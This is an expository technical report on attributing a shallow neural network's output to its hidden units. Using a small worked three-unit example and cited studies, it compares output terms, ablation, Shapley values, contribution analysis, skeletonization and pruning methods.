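# Attributing a shallow network's output to individual hidden units

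## One hidden layer and the question of which units matter

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many small computing units, also called neurons. Each unit computes a weighted sum of several numbers and passes on a single number. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights on example data until the network's outputs are close to the correct ones. A network with one hidden layer has a single row of units between its input and its output. These units are called "hidden" because they are neither the input nor the output.

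Attributing a network's output to its hidden units means dividing the output among them. This has practical uses. Bullinaria, in *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, mentions countries where a lender must give a reason for refusing credit, and where blaming the network is not enough. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, wanted to repair a face-recognition model by finding the few units responsible for its biased predictions and switching them off. But there are several sensible ways to divide an output, and they can give different results even on a network small enough to work out by hand.

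### The network

The input is a list of numbers, x = (x1, ..., xn): the pixels of an image, say, or the word counts of a review. Hidden unit j has a weight w_ji for each input number xi, plus one extra number a_j, its bias. It adds everything up,

z_j = a_j + w_j1 x1 + ... + w_jn xn,

and applies a fixed non-linear function g to the total. The result, h_j(x) = g(z_j), is the unit's activation.

We need only two choices of g here. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), leaves positive totals unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

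The output is then a second weighted sum, this time over the hidden units:

f(x) = b + Σ_j v_j h_j(x).

The number v_j is the output weight of unit j, and b is the output's own bias. This f(x) is the logit.

Without g, the hidden layer would add nothing, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in their widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate why the non-linearity matters with "exclusive or", which equals 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. A single weighted sum with a cut-off can't compute this function, but a network with two hidden units can, using ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2 ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). The second unit is zero unless both inputs are 1, in which case subtracting twice its value cancels the first unit's output.

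A logit can be any real number. When the network answers a yes-or-no question, a sigmoid turns the logit into a probability of "yes". A logit of 0 becomes 0.5 and a logit of 3 becomes 0.953. The same increase in the logit can change the probability by different amounts. Going from 0 to 1 adds 0.231 to the probability, while going from 3 to 4 adds only 0.029.

With more than two possible answers, each answer k has its own bias and its own output weights, and so its own logit f_k(x), built from the same hidden units. The softmax function converts the whole set into probabilities that add up to 1:

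p_k = e^(f_k) / Σ_m e^(f_m).

In Jurafsky and Martin's example with six logits, the largest, 3.2, receives a probability of 0.74, and the second largest, 1.2, receives 0.10. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. A hidden unit with the same output weight for every answer adds the same amount to each logit, so it doesn't change the probabilities.

### A network with three hidden units

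One small network will serve for all the calculations. Its weights are invented for the purpose, not trained. It has two inputs, three hidden units and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1)

h2 = ReLU(x2)

h3 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

f = −1 + 2 h1 + 3 h2 − 1.5 h3

Units 1 and 2 each follow a single input. Unit 3 has the same form as the cancelling unit in the exclusive-or network and plays a similar role, since its negative output weight lowers the logit once the inputs are jointly large. The main example is the input x = (2, 1), where the activations are (2, 1, 2) and the logit is −1 + 4 + 3 − 3 = 3. The table lists a few other inputs for comparison.

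| Input (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | h3 | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.269 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.731 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.881 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.924 |
| (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.953 |

Raising x1 from 0 to 1 adds 2 to the logit when x2 is 0 but only 0.5 when x2 is 1, because of unit 3.

### How much is due to each unit?

The question is how much each hidden unit contributes to a given output on a given input. In the small network, the logit at (2, 1) is 3, and we want to know how much of that comes from each of units 1, 2 and 3. It is easy to answer a different question by mistake.

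What a unit responds to is a related but separate question from how it affects the output. Unit 3 responds to inputs whose sum exceeds 1. That would still be true if its output weight were +1.5 instead of −1.5, or if the weight were 0 and the unit had no effect on the output. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) treats these as separate functions to explain. The first runs from the input to the unit's activation, and the second runs from that activation to the output, with the rest of the layer left as it is. They may well need different methods.

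Bullinaria's chapter shows how studying activations alone can mislead. Its network has one hidden layer of 300 sigmoid units and converts spelling to sound, one letter at a time. After training on 2,998 one-syllable words, it pronounced all of them correctly, including the irregular ones. Yet when Bullinaria grouped the words by how similar their hidden activations were, "give" landed among words like "gibe", and "pint" among words like "tint". Anyone looking only at the clusters would have concluded that the network had failed to learn the exceptions. The clustering counted every hidden unit equally, but the output layer weights them very differently. Projecting the activations through the output weights removed the anomaly, as it had to, because that projection is the logit.

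A unit's activation can track something meaningful and also affect the output, but showing the effect on the output takes a second experiment. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) describes the "sentiment neuron", which Radford and colleagues found in 2017 in a language model much larger than the networks here. The neuron's activation reflected whether a text was positive or negative, but that alone doesn't show how much the neuron matters to the output. The evidence for that came when the researchers fixed its value by hand while the model was generating text, and the text came out positive with the value at one.

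The other related question is which input features matter. At (2, 1), a small increase in x1 raises the logit by 0.5 per unit of x1, which is the sum of +2 through unit 1 and −1.5 through unit 3. An input score measures the net effect, which makes x1 look rather unimportant. Scoring the hidden units requires separating the two contributions.

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that attribution to input features, to training examples and to internal components such as neurons all rely on much the same techniques. In a shallow network, one can treat the hidden activations as the inputs to the output layer and apply a method designed for input features. Ghorbani and Zou object to this shortcut in deep networks because it ignores how a neuron interacts with neurons in other layers, but that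 objection does not apply to a network with only one hidden layer.

### Compared with what?

Attributing some amount of an output to a unit means comparing the network's actual state with a baseline, a reference state in which the unit is in some sense not contributing. The baseline may be an activation of zero, the unit's average activation over some data, or its activation on a chosen reference input. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, give the black image as a possible reference input for an image network. They point out that every attribution method works by perturbing something and observing the output, and that the baseline helps define the perturbation.

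The baseline also determines how much there is to explain. If all three hidden units in the small network are set to zero, the logit is −1, which is the output bias. Against that baseline, the difference to divide among the units at input (2, 1) is 4. Against the reference input (1, 1), where the logit is 2.5, the difference is 0.5, which is equally correct.

A unit's average activation and its activation on the average input can give different baselines, because a ReLU does not commute with taking an average. Suppose the data consist of two inputs, (0, 0) and (2, 1). Unit 3's average activation is (0 + 2)/2 = 1, but its activation on the average input, (1, 0.5), is ReLU(0.5) = 0.5.

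When Ghorbani and Zou "zero out" a unit in an image network, they set it to its mean output over a set of validation images, not to zero. They use the mean because it preserves the average signal leaving the layer, which a literal zero would disturb.

### One input or a whole dataset

Everything so far concerns a single input. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) uses the standard terms "local" for an explanation of one prediction and "global" for an explanation of a model's behaviour across a dataset. The same distinction applies to hidden units. At (2, 1), unit 3 is active and lowers the logit, but it is inactive on any input whose sum is 1 or less. Its average effect against a zero baseline would therefore be close to zero over a dataset of mostly small inputs, and that average would be a poor guide to its effect at (2, 1).

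Averaging a unit's effects over several inputs can also cancel them out. If the reference input is (1, 1), unit 3's reference activation is 1. Its activation is 0 at (0, 0) and 2 at (2, 1). With an output weight of −1.5, the unit therefore raises the logit by 1.5 at the first input and lowers it by 1.5 at the second, relative to the reference. The average effect is zero, even though the unit changed the logit both times. Averaging the absolute values gives 1.5 but loses the direction of the effects.

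Dhamdhere and colleagues report both kinds of score for a deep image-recognition network with 5,484 filters, which are roughly the image-network counterpart of hidden units. For any one image, 5 to 10 filters were enough to account for the classification. Most of these filters varied from image to image, but some recurred across images with quite different labels, including one that detected glare and another that detected red regions.

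A unit's score for a dataset can be an average of its scores on single inputs. It can also measure how the unit affects a quantity defined over the whole dataset, such as the share of test images the network classifies correctly.

### Four scores and three choices

Researchers have proposed many ways to score a hidden unit. Four of them cover most of the ground:

- The output term is the unit's activation times its output weight, c_j = v_j h_j(x), which Sanger introduced in 1989 under the name "contribution".
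- The ablation score is the change in a chosen quantity when the unit's activation goes to its baseline value and all the weights stay as they are.
- Conductance, which Dhamdhere and colleagues devised, is the part of the output change, along a path from a baseline input to the actual input, that passes through the unit.
- The neuron Shapley value, which Ghorbani and Zou adapted from game theory, is the effect of switching the unit on, averaged over all the orders in which one could switch on the units.

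Covert and colleagues classified 26 methods for scoring input features according to how each one removes a feature, which model behaviour it examines, and how it summarises the feature's influence. Methods for scoring hidden units differ in much the same ways.

Attribution starts with choosing which output to measure, because the same prediction can be expressed on different scales. For the input (2, 1), the small network gives a logit of 3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.953 for "yes". If "yes" is the correct answer, the loss is 0.049. The loss is the penalty that training tries to reduce, calculated here as minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer.

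Then there is the baseline, for the reasons above.

The remaining choice is whether the other units stay fixed while one unit changes. Hidden units in a single layer do not feed into one another, so forcing unit 1 from 2 down to 0 leaves units 2 and 3 unchanged. Lowering the input x1 from 2 to 0, however, takes both unit 1 and unit 3 to zero. Ablation holds the other units at their actual activations, conductance lets all the units change with the input, and the Shapley value uses every combination of units being on or off. Much of this does not matter for the logit, which is a plain sum over the units, but it matters more for probabilities and losses.

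Researchers studying language models still face these choices. Each layer of a language model contains a block with a single hidden layer, though the block's output feeds further layers and is not itself the logit. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) scored individual neurons in these blocks in Llama 3.1 8B. The task was to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are". They measured the difference between the logits of the two verb forms, "are" minus "is". They used each neuron's activation on a matching sentence with the other grammatical number ("The parent") as its baseline, or zero in a variant without matched sentences. They averaged the scores over 300 sentence pairs.

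The check of the ranking left only the top-scoring neurons untouched and set all the rest to their mean activations. With about 200 neurons untouched, the preference for the correct verb form remained almost intact on held-out sentences. The check used a different baseline from the scoring, and it replaced thousands of neurons at once, whereas the scoring considered them one at a time.

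## The view that a unit's score is its term in the output sum

The simplest of the four scores needs no extra experiment. Hidden unit j appears in exactly one place in the sum that makes up the logit, and its score is what stands there, the output term c_j = v_j h_j(x). For the example network at the input (2, 1):

| Hidden unit | Activation | Output weight | Output term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
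| 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | −1.5 | −3 |

The three terms add up to 4, and the bias of −1 brings the logit to 3.

The main argument for this score is that it is exact. The network has to multiply each activation by its output weight to produce an output, so a single forward pass (one run from input to output) gives every unit's score. The score's sign also shows that unit 3 lowers the logit. The terms account for everything in the output sum except the bias, which belongs to no hidden unit. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, includes the bias too by treating it as the weight of an extra unit whose activation is always 1, which here would add a fourth term of −1.

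When a network has several possible answers, each hidden unit contributes a separate term to each answer's logit. The same activation can raise one logit and lower another.

### Why activation or weight alone misleads

Units 1 and 3 have the same activation at (2, 1), but unit 1 raises the logit by 4 and unit 3 lowers it by 3. Output weight alone doesn't determine a unit's contribution either. Unit 2 has the largest weight, but unit 1 has the larger term, and at the input (1, 0) unit 2 adds nothing to the logit, whatever its weight.

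For ReLU units, a deeper reason to use the product is that activation and output weight each depend on an arbitrary choice of scale, which cancels when they are multiplied. Because ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z) for any positive α, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged on every input. For unit 2, this raises the activation at (2, 1) from 1 to 10 and lowers the output weight from 3 to 0.3, so the term is still 3.

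Sigmoid units can't be rescaled in this way, but they do have a mirror image, because σ(z) = 1 − σ(−z). Reversing the sign of a unit's incoming weights and bias changes its activation from h to 1 − h. Changing its output weight from v to −v and adding v to the output bias then restores the original logit on every input, but the unit's output term changes from vh to −v(1 − h) = vh − v. For example, a unit with an output weight of 2 and an activation of 0.9 has a term of 1.8, while its mirror image has a term of −0.2.

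For sigmoid units, the claim that the terms omit only the bias is weaker than it sounds, because part of what counts as bias depends on how the network is written. The choice shifts each unit's term only by a constant, so the change in a term from one input to another is the same in both versions.

### Sanger's contribution analysis

The same objection to looking at one factor at a time motivated Sanger's 1989 method, contribution analysis. Shultz and Elman summarise the argument in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*: a large weight may contribute little if the sending unit is barely active, as may a large activation passing through a small weight.

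Sanger tried the method on a small version of NETtalk, a network with one hidden layer that converts written English into speech sounds. The analysis began with a three-dimensional array of contributions, indexed by output unit, hidden unit and input pattern. For Bullinaria's reading model, with 300 hidden units and 12,744 letters in context, such an array has about 3.8 million terms for each output unit.

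Sanger therefore cut the array into two-dimensional slices and ran a principal components analysis on each, looking for a few combinations of variables that account for most of the variation. A slice for one output unit shows how the contributions to that output are distributed across the hidden units. A slice for one hidden unit shows which outputs that unit affects, and on which inputs.

Shultz and Elman extended the method to networks that grow during training. The training algorithm, cascade-correlation, adds hidden units one at a time, each in a layer of its own, and connects every input and every hidden unit directly to the output. These networks have more than one hidden layer, but the output still sums weighted activations, so every hidden unit and every input has a term.

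#### The sign of the target

Sanger's contribution had a third factor that the output term lacks, the sign of the target (the correct output for that input). Shultz and Elman kept the sign because they wanted a measure of correctness. With it included, a positive contribution pushes the output towards the right answer and a negative one pushes it away. If the right answer for the example network at (2, 1) were "no", the contributions would be −4, −3 and 3, and only unit 3 would push the output towards that answer.

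Their own results made them doubt this choice. One of their tasks was to decide which of two interlocking spirals a point lies on, with 97 points on each. Every point (x, y) on one spiral has a mirror image (−x, −y) on the other. The analysis treated mirror-image points as alike, so it did not separate the spirals.

Multiplying by the target's sign could cause this. Suppose an input feeds the output directly with a weight of 1. At x = 2, where the target is positive, its contribution is 2. At the mirror-image point, its term is −2, but the target is also negative, so multiplying by the target's sign gives 2 again. This removes a difference that the network could use to tell the spirals apart.

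Shultz and Oshima-Takane (1994), in *Analysis of unscaled contributions in cross connected networks*, dropped the target's sign and reported more interesting results without it. Shultz, Oshima-Takane and Takane, in *Analysis of Unstandardized Contributions in Cross Connected Networks*, added that there is a reason in principle to drop it, since the training algorithm uses targets only to correct errors and they play no part in computing the output. Dropping the sign loses the distinction between units that help and units that hinder, but anyone who knows the right answer can restore it by comparing signs afterwards.

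Dropping the sign wasn't enough to separate the spirals. The earlier analyses had used correlations between contributions, and a correlation ignores the size of the quantities it compares. Since the output weight v_j is the same for every input,

corr(c_j, c_k) = ± corr(h_j, h_k),

with a minus sign if the two output weights have opposite signs. Apart from those signs, this is just the correlation between activations, and the size of the weights has dropped out. Covariances keep it:

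cov(c_j, c_k) = v_j v_k cov(h_j, h_k).

When Shultz and colleagues used covariances of the plain, unsigned products, two of the components together separated all but 11 of the 97 points on each spiral. Covariances also have the advantage that replacing a sigmoid unit by its mirror image does not change them, since by the algebra above it only shifts the unit's term by a constant.

### When one term exceeds the total

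Bullinaria used output terms for a different purpose, to predict how well a network survives damage. The quantity of interest is the ratio of one term to the total, with the bias included in the total:

C_j = c_j / f(x).

Removing unit j, in the sense of setting its activation to zero, takes its term out of the sum and leaves

f(x) − c_j = f(x)(1 − C_j).

If C_j is greater than 1, the factor in brackets is negative, so the logit changes sign and, in a network with a yes-or-no output, the answer flips. In the example network at (2, 1), the ratios for units 1, 2 and 3 are 4/3, 1 and −1. Without unit 1, the logit is −1 and the answer changes from "yes" to "no". Without unit 2, the logit is 0, which is undecided. Without unit 3, it rises to 6.

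That follows from arithmetic, but how often real networks contain such terms is an empirical question, and the answer depends heavily on network size. Bullinaria gave the reading model about ten times as many hidden units as it needed to learn its words. The model was meant to simulate brain damage and acquired dyslexia, so it had to lose its abilities gradually rather than collapse when one unit was removed.

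The measurements come from a simpler model that Bullinaria had developed with Nick Chater. In networks with the minimum number of hidden units, every input pattern had at least one term with a ratio above 1. The share of such patterns fell as the networks grew, and reached zero above about 150 hidden units. Bullinaria later compared 10,000 ratios from each of two networks with 10 inputs and 10 outputs. Many terms were much larger than their total in the network with 30 hidden units, but very few were in the network with 100.

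An earlier experiment shows how a network can depend on single units. Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a network with 16 hidden units to copy eight binary digits, except that it had to flip the last three if the first four were all 1 or all 0. Although the network had twice the minimum number of hidden units for the task, removing one of them produced an error rate of 50% on the exceptions and only 0.9% on the rest. Removing another produced 25% on the exceptions and 50% on the rest. Bullinaria and Chater attributed these errors to a few units that happened to have a large effect on the output but had no identifiable function of their own. The errors alone might suggest that the network had separate parts for the rule and the exception.

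Keeping every ratio below 1 protects a network against losing one unit, but not against losing several. If N units each have a ratio of 1/N, removing them all reduces the total to zero. Bullinaria therefore also counted patterns with ratios above 0.5 and above 0.3, and concluded that a reasonably robust network needs tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units.

The ratio is a good guide to whether an answer will flip, but a poor way to compare a unit's importance across inputs. Because the total is in the denominator, a high ratio can mean either a large term or a close decision. At the input (0.6, 0), unit 1 of the example network has a term of 1.2 and the logit is 0.2, which gives a ratio of 6. At (2, 1), its term is more than three times as large, but its ratio is only 1.33.

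### Contributions in deeper networks

A unit in an early layer of a deep network has no single output weight, and so no output term, because its activation passes through further non-linear layers before it reaches the output. A common substitute is activation times gradient, where the gradient is the rate at which the output changes as the activation changes. In a network with one hidden layer, the gradient of the logit with respect to h_j is v_j, so this product equals the output term. Evidence from deep networks therefore concerns a generalisation of the output term, and can support the idea of combining activation with influence on the output but can't test the exact sum.

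Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, compared contributions with activations in ResNet-50, a deep image-classification network. They call their method CODEC. For each of 50,000 images, they calculated how much each channel contributed to the largest logit. A channel is a group of units that apply the same filter at different places in the image. Their standard method for calculating contributions was integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a baseline. With one hidden layer and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients also gives a unit's term in the output sum.

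Contributions were sparser than activations at every layer examined, meaning that fewer channels accounted for most of the total. Contributions also have a sign. Activations in ResNet-50 are never negative, so they don't distinguish a channel that strongly suppresses an answer from one that supports it, but contributions do. Unit 3 in the example network is a small case of this.

Melander and colleagues then trained a second network to find groups of channels whose contributions rise and fall together, and did the same for activations. The groups based on contributions tracked image classes more closely. Some of that advantage is built into the comparison, because the contributions are to the largest logit, which is the predicted class's logit. The predicted class therefore affects the contributions in a way that it doesn't affect the activations.

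The removal experiments are more persuasive. Melander and colleagues needed to remove fewer channels to abolish the network's ability to recognise a given class when they chose the channels by contribution rather than by activation. Removing 2% of the channels for black widow spiders greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. In a vision transformer, a different type of image network, contributions again did better than activations, but the removals worked less well overall. These results all concern groups of channels, so they are only indirect evidence about any single channel's score.

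#### A comparison of eight scores

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) compared eight ways of scoring neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. They were looking for "communities", small groups of neurons that perform the same function across many prompts. One community of six neurons, for example, makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel.

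In their procedure, the score has one job. For each prompt, it picks the top five neurons in each layer at the point where the model predicts the next word or word fragment. An algorithm then groups neurons that the score often picks together, and each group faces three tests on new prompts. All three apply to the same set of layers, and all measure how far the model's predicted probabilities move:

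- Removing the group must change the prediction substantially.
- Keeping the group and removing the other neurons in those layers must leave the prediction nearly intact.
- Removing the group and the other neurons together must change the prediction substantially, because otherwise the second test would be too easy to pass.

The last two tests exempt a few neurons that are important on a large share of prompts. Coverage is the percentage of the 852,263 prompts on which at least one group passes all three tests. The results below use up to 10,000 groups per score.

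| Score for choosing neurons | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient of the top prediction's log probability | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × the same gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient of the actual next token's log probability | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient of the margin between the top two predictions | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × length of the neuron's output weight vector | 2.74% |
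| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |
| Shuffled groups, for comparison | 2.91% |

The 9.94% coverage measures the whole procedure, including the grouping algorithm and the thresholds for passing, so it isn't the share of neurons that the score gets right. It also depends on the prompts, many of which may not rely on small groups of neurons. Coverage doesn't measure whether any one neuron's score is accurate, because it depends only on which neurons are in the top five. The scores in this comparison also have no sign, since Shilov and colleagues used absolute values.

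The differences between rows are more informative, because all rows come from the same tests. Activation alone did slightly worse than groups with randomly shuffled members. The gradient alone, which is the counterpart of the output weight, did much better, and the product of activation and gradient did better still. One would expect this pattern from Sanger's argument.

At first sight the sixth row looks like bad news for the output term, since it too multiplies an activation by something to do with output weights. But the length of a weight vector combines a neuron's weights in all directions, whether or not they affect the prediction in question. The output term uses only the weight to the output under study. The difference is easy to see in a network with one hidden layer and a softmax, where the top-scoring method in the table becomes, before taking the absolute value,

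h_j × (v_kj − Σ_m p_m v_mj).

Here k is the predicted answer, v_kj is unit j's output weight for that answer, and the sum is the probability-weighted average of the unit's output weights over all answers. If a unit has the same large weight for every answer, its weight vector is long but the bracket is zero, as it should be.

Shilov and colleagues also checked their preferred score against neurons that other researchers had linked to arithmetic by a different method. In one layer, the 40 neurons with the highest average scores included 17 of the 28 known neurons for addition problems and 14 of the 15 for questions about weekdays. This is a better test of the score than coverage, although it involves only one kind of task.

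### What happens after the sum

The obvious objection to output terms is that people rarely care about logits. They care about a probability, or about whether the answer was right, and a term doesn't reflect how the logit is converted into either. In the example network at (2, 1), unit 2 has a term of 3, and removing that term lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.953 to 0.5. If the output bias were 6 instead of −1, the logit would be 10, and removing the same term would lower the probability only from 0.99995 to 0.9991.

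Defenders of this view reply that the logit is what the network computes. The sigmoid that follows has no weights and is the same for every network that uses it. Replacing it with another squashing function would change the probabilities but leave each unit's term the same. The sigmoid is also always increasing, so the yes-or-no answer depends only on the sign of the logit.

This seems right about what the hidden units do, but it slightly overstates how separate the two stages are, since training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss that depends on the squashed output. Someone may also reasonably need to know how much a unit matters to a probability, and the terms alone aren't enough to determine that.

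With more than two possible answers, the reply also needs amending, because only the differences between logits matter. A unit's contribution to the choice between answers k and m is the difference between its two terms, (v_kj − v_mj) h_j(x). This is still activation times a fixed weight, and these differences, summed over all units and added to the difference between the two biases, equal the gap between the two logits.

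## The view that a unit's score is what is lost when it is removed

Someone who cares about a network's accuracy more than its logits can switch off a hidden unit and count the mistakes. This is ablation, and it has four steps:

1. Choose a quantity to measure, such as a logit, a probability, the loss, or the share of correct answers over a dataset.
2. Run the network normally and record the quantity.
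3. Run it again on the same inputs with the same weights, but replace the unit's activation with its baseline value.
4. Take the difference between the two results.

For a quantity that should be high, such as accuracy, the score is the value with the unit minus the value without it. For a loss or an error, the subtraction is reversed, so a positive score always means the unit improved performance. The calculations below replace a removed unit's activation with a baseline of zero, but other baselines fit the definition equally well and can change the ranking.

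A unit's ablation score equals its output term when measured on the logit, but differs when measured on other quantities. In the example network at (2, 1), removing unit 1 lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.953 to 0.269. If "yes" is the right answer, removing the unit also raises the loss from 0.049 to 1.313.

### The case for ablation

The main attraction of ablation is that it intervenes on the network, so it can separate units that influence the answer from units that merely correlate with it. Mozer and Smolensky demonstrated this on input units in *Skeletonization* (1988). They trained a network with four inputs, whose correlations with the correct output were 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. The network needed only the first input, but the weights on the four inputs still followed the correlations, averaging 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01 over 100 runs. Removing the first input raised the error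 by 5.36, while removing any of the others made almost no difference.

Ablation also works for any measurable quantity, including accuracy, which changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient. It answers the practical question of whether the network can do without a unit. Take the five inputs (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 1), and suppose that the example network answers them all correctly, with "no" for the first and "yes" for the rest. Removing unit 1 changes the answers to (1, 0) and (2, 1) to "no", and accuracy falls from 100% to 60%. Removing unit 2 changes two answers and leaves a third undecided. Removing unit 3 changes no answers, so the network can do without it on these five inputs, even though its output term at (2, 1) is −3.

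### Fixed weights or retraining

Ablation leaves all the weights unchanged. Pruning, which permanently removes units to make a network smaller, is often followed by retraining, and removing a unit may then harm performance much less. Mozer and Smolensky mention a unit whose activation is nearly constant. Suppose the activation is always 1 and the output weight is 2. Zeroing the unit lowers the logit by 2 on every input, which could change many answers. Retraining can restore every logit exactly by adding 2 to the output bias.

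Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, derive an exact formula for the two parts of this cost in a network that outputs probabilities. When one unit in a layer goes, the average rise in the loss is

information lost + increase in mismatch.

The information lost is what the unit's activation indicated about the correct answer beyond what the rest of the layer indicates. Retraining the later layers cannot recover it. The mismatch is the gap between the network's probabilities and the best probabilities obtainable from its activations. It usually grows after an ablation because the later weights were trained with the unit present. Gutknecht and colleagues note that the mismatch may account for most of the damage. It accounts for all of the damage from removing the unit that is always 1.

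Retraining the network after a unit is removed is a poor test of what that unit contributed to an existing output, because the retrained network computes a different function. It is the right test for someone who wants a smaller network.

### Skeletonization

Mozer and Smolensky's purpose was to trim networks down to a "skeleton" of essential units. They defined a unit's relevance as

ρ_j = error without unit j − error with unit j,

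where the error covers the whole training set. Calculating this directly takes a separate pass through the training set for every unit, so they looked for a cheaper estimate. (With one hidden layer there is little need for one today, since a single pass gives all the output terms and one can subtract them from the logits afterwards.)

Their estimate uses an imaginary gate α_j, a number that multiplies the unit's activation on its way to the next layer. At α_j = 1 the unit works normally, and at α_j = 0 it is gone. Relevance is therefore the error at 0 minus the error at 1. Mozer and Smolensky measured the slope of the error at α_j = 1 and assumed that the error follows the same straight line all the way to 0, which gives

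ρ_j ≈ −∂(error)/∂α_j, evaluated at α_j = 1.

Backpropagation, the procedure that calculates gradients during training, gives this slope for every unit at once, without changing any gate. The slope fluctuated a lot during training, so they used a running average, with a weight of 0.8 on the old value and 0.2 on the new one.

The straight-line assumption is a strong one. In the four-input example, the estimated effect of removing the first input was 0.46, but the actual effect was 5.36. That estimate was still by far the largest of the four, and only the order of the estimates matters for trimming.

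#### Why they changed the error function

Training minimised the squared error, (t − o)², where t is the target and o the output. Its slope contains the factor t − o, which shrinks towards zero as the output approaches the target. If the output is almost exactly right on the cases a unit handles, the unit therefore gets a very low estimate, even if removing it would greatly increase the error. To estimate relevance, Mozer and Smolensky instead used a linear error, |t − o|, whose slope has no such factor.

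They tested this on a task with a rule and an exception. The network had four binary inputs, A to D, and its output had to be on when A and B were both on, or when all four inputs were off. With two hidden units, training produced one unit for the rule, which accounts for 15 of the 16 cases, and one for the exception. Over 100 runs, the linear error gave the rule unit an average relevance of 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17. The squared error reversed the order, giving the rule unit 0.029 and the exception unit 0.033. The network always learned the exception last, so that case had the largest remaining error and dominated the squared-error estimate.

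The linear version turns out to be close to a score from the previous section. The targets were 1 or −1 and the output units had a squashing function s, so the output always fell slightly short of the target. With one hidden layer, the estimate then works out as

Σ sign(t) × s′(f) × c_j,

summed over the training cases, where s′(f) is the slope of the squashing function. Apart from that slope, this is Sanger's contribution, including the sign of the target. The slope s′(f) also shrinks as the output nears its target, so the linear error reduces the original problem without quite removing it.

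#### Trimming networks

Mozer and Smolensky built a skeleton by training the network, removing the least relevant unit, retraining, and repeating. One task was a multiplexor, in which two of six binary inputs select which of the other four the network should copy to its output. Networks that started with four hidden units failed to learn this in 17 of 100 runs. Networks that started with eight and shrank to four never failed. Their median number of training passes, including retraining, was 45, compared with 52 for the networks that started with four.

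This is good evidence for starting with spare units, but weak evidence for the relevance score, because there was no comparison with removing hidden units at random. Another task did include a comparison with random removal, but of inputs. The network had to sort pictures of trains using seven features, and either of two pairs of features was enough. Trimming by relevance left one of those pairs in all 100 runs, while random removal would do so 9.5% of the time.

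### A slope of zero for every unit

With a squared error, the slope estimate can fail much more badly than it did in the rule-and-exception task. If the output is a plain logit with no squashing function, and training has found the output weights that minimise the mean squared error, the slope estimate is exactly zero for every hidden unit, however much the network depends on that unit. The derivation below is this report's own.

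Let y be the target, r = y − f the residual, and E[·] an average over the training data. Setting unit j's gate to α_j takes (1 − α_j)c_j away from the output and so adds it to the residual. The mean squared error becomes

E[r²] + 2(1 − α_j) E[r c_j] + (1 − α_j)² E[c_j²].

At the least-squares fit, the derivative of the error with respect to v_j is zero, so E[r h_j] = 0. Since c_j = v_j h_j, E[r c_j] is also zero, and the middle term disappears. The remaining terms form a parabola in α_j with its minimum at α_j = 1. The slope there is zero, but closing the gate completely raises the error by E[c_j²], the mean square of the unit's output term.

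The example network fits the same five inputs perfectly when the targets are its own logits. The last column of the table shows the error after a unit is removed and least squares refits the output bias and the output weights of the two remaining units.

| Hidden unit | Slope estimate | Cost of removal, weights fixed | Cost of removal, output layer refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.80 | 0.40 |
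| 2 | 0 | 5.40 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.25 | 0.18 |

Without unit 3, for example, the best refitted output is −0.4 + 0.8 h1 + 2.1 h2, which is never off by more than 0.6.

The linear error doesn't reliably help. The estimate becomes E[sign(r) c_j], which is also zero if the residual is equally likely to be positive or negative whatever the activations are. The linear error worked for Mozer and Smolensky because their outputs always fell short of the targets. Weight decay, which adds a penalty of λ Σ v_j² to the squared error during training, makes the slope estimate 2λ v_j². This is no longer zero, but it ranks the units by the size of their output weights and ignores their activations.

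Reed and Marks (1999) explain in *Neural Smithing* that later pruning methods use the curvature of the error because the gradient is close to zero in a well-trained network. Optimal Brain Damage, by Le Cun, Denker and Solla, scores a weight as half its square times the second derivative of the error. For an output weight in the least-squares case, the second derivative is 2E[h_j²], so the score is E[c_j²], which is exactly the increase in error when the unit is removed. Hassibi and Stork's Optimal Brain Surgeon, from *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, also adjusts the remaining weights. Applied to the output layer alone, it gives the last column of the table.

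Both methods are exact here only because the squared error is quadratic in the output weights. Reed and Marks compared Optimal Brain Damage scores with the actual increase in error from deleting weights in a network with 10 inputs, 3 hidden units and 10 outputs. At first, low scores predicted fairly well which weights could be deleted with little damage. After some pruning, deleting a low-scoring weight could do much more damage than deleting a higher-scoring one.

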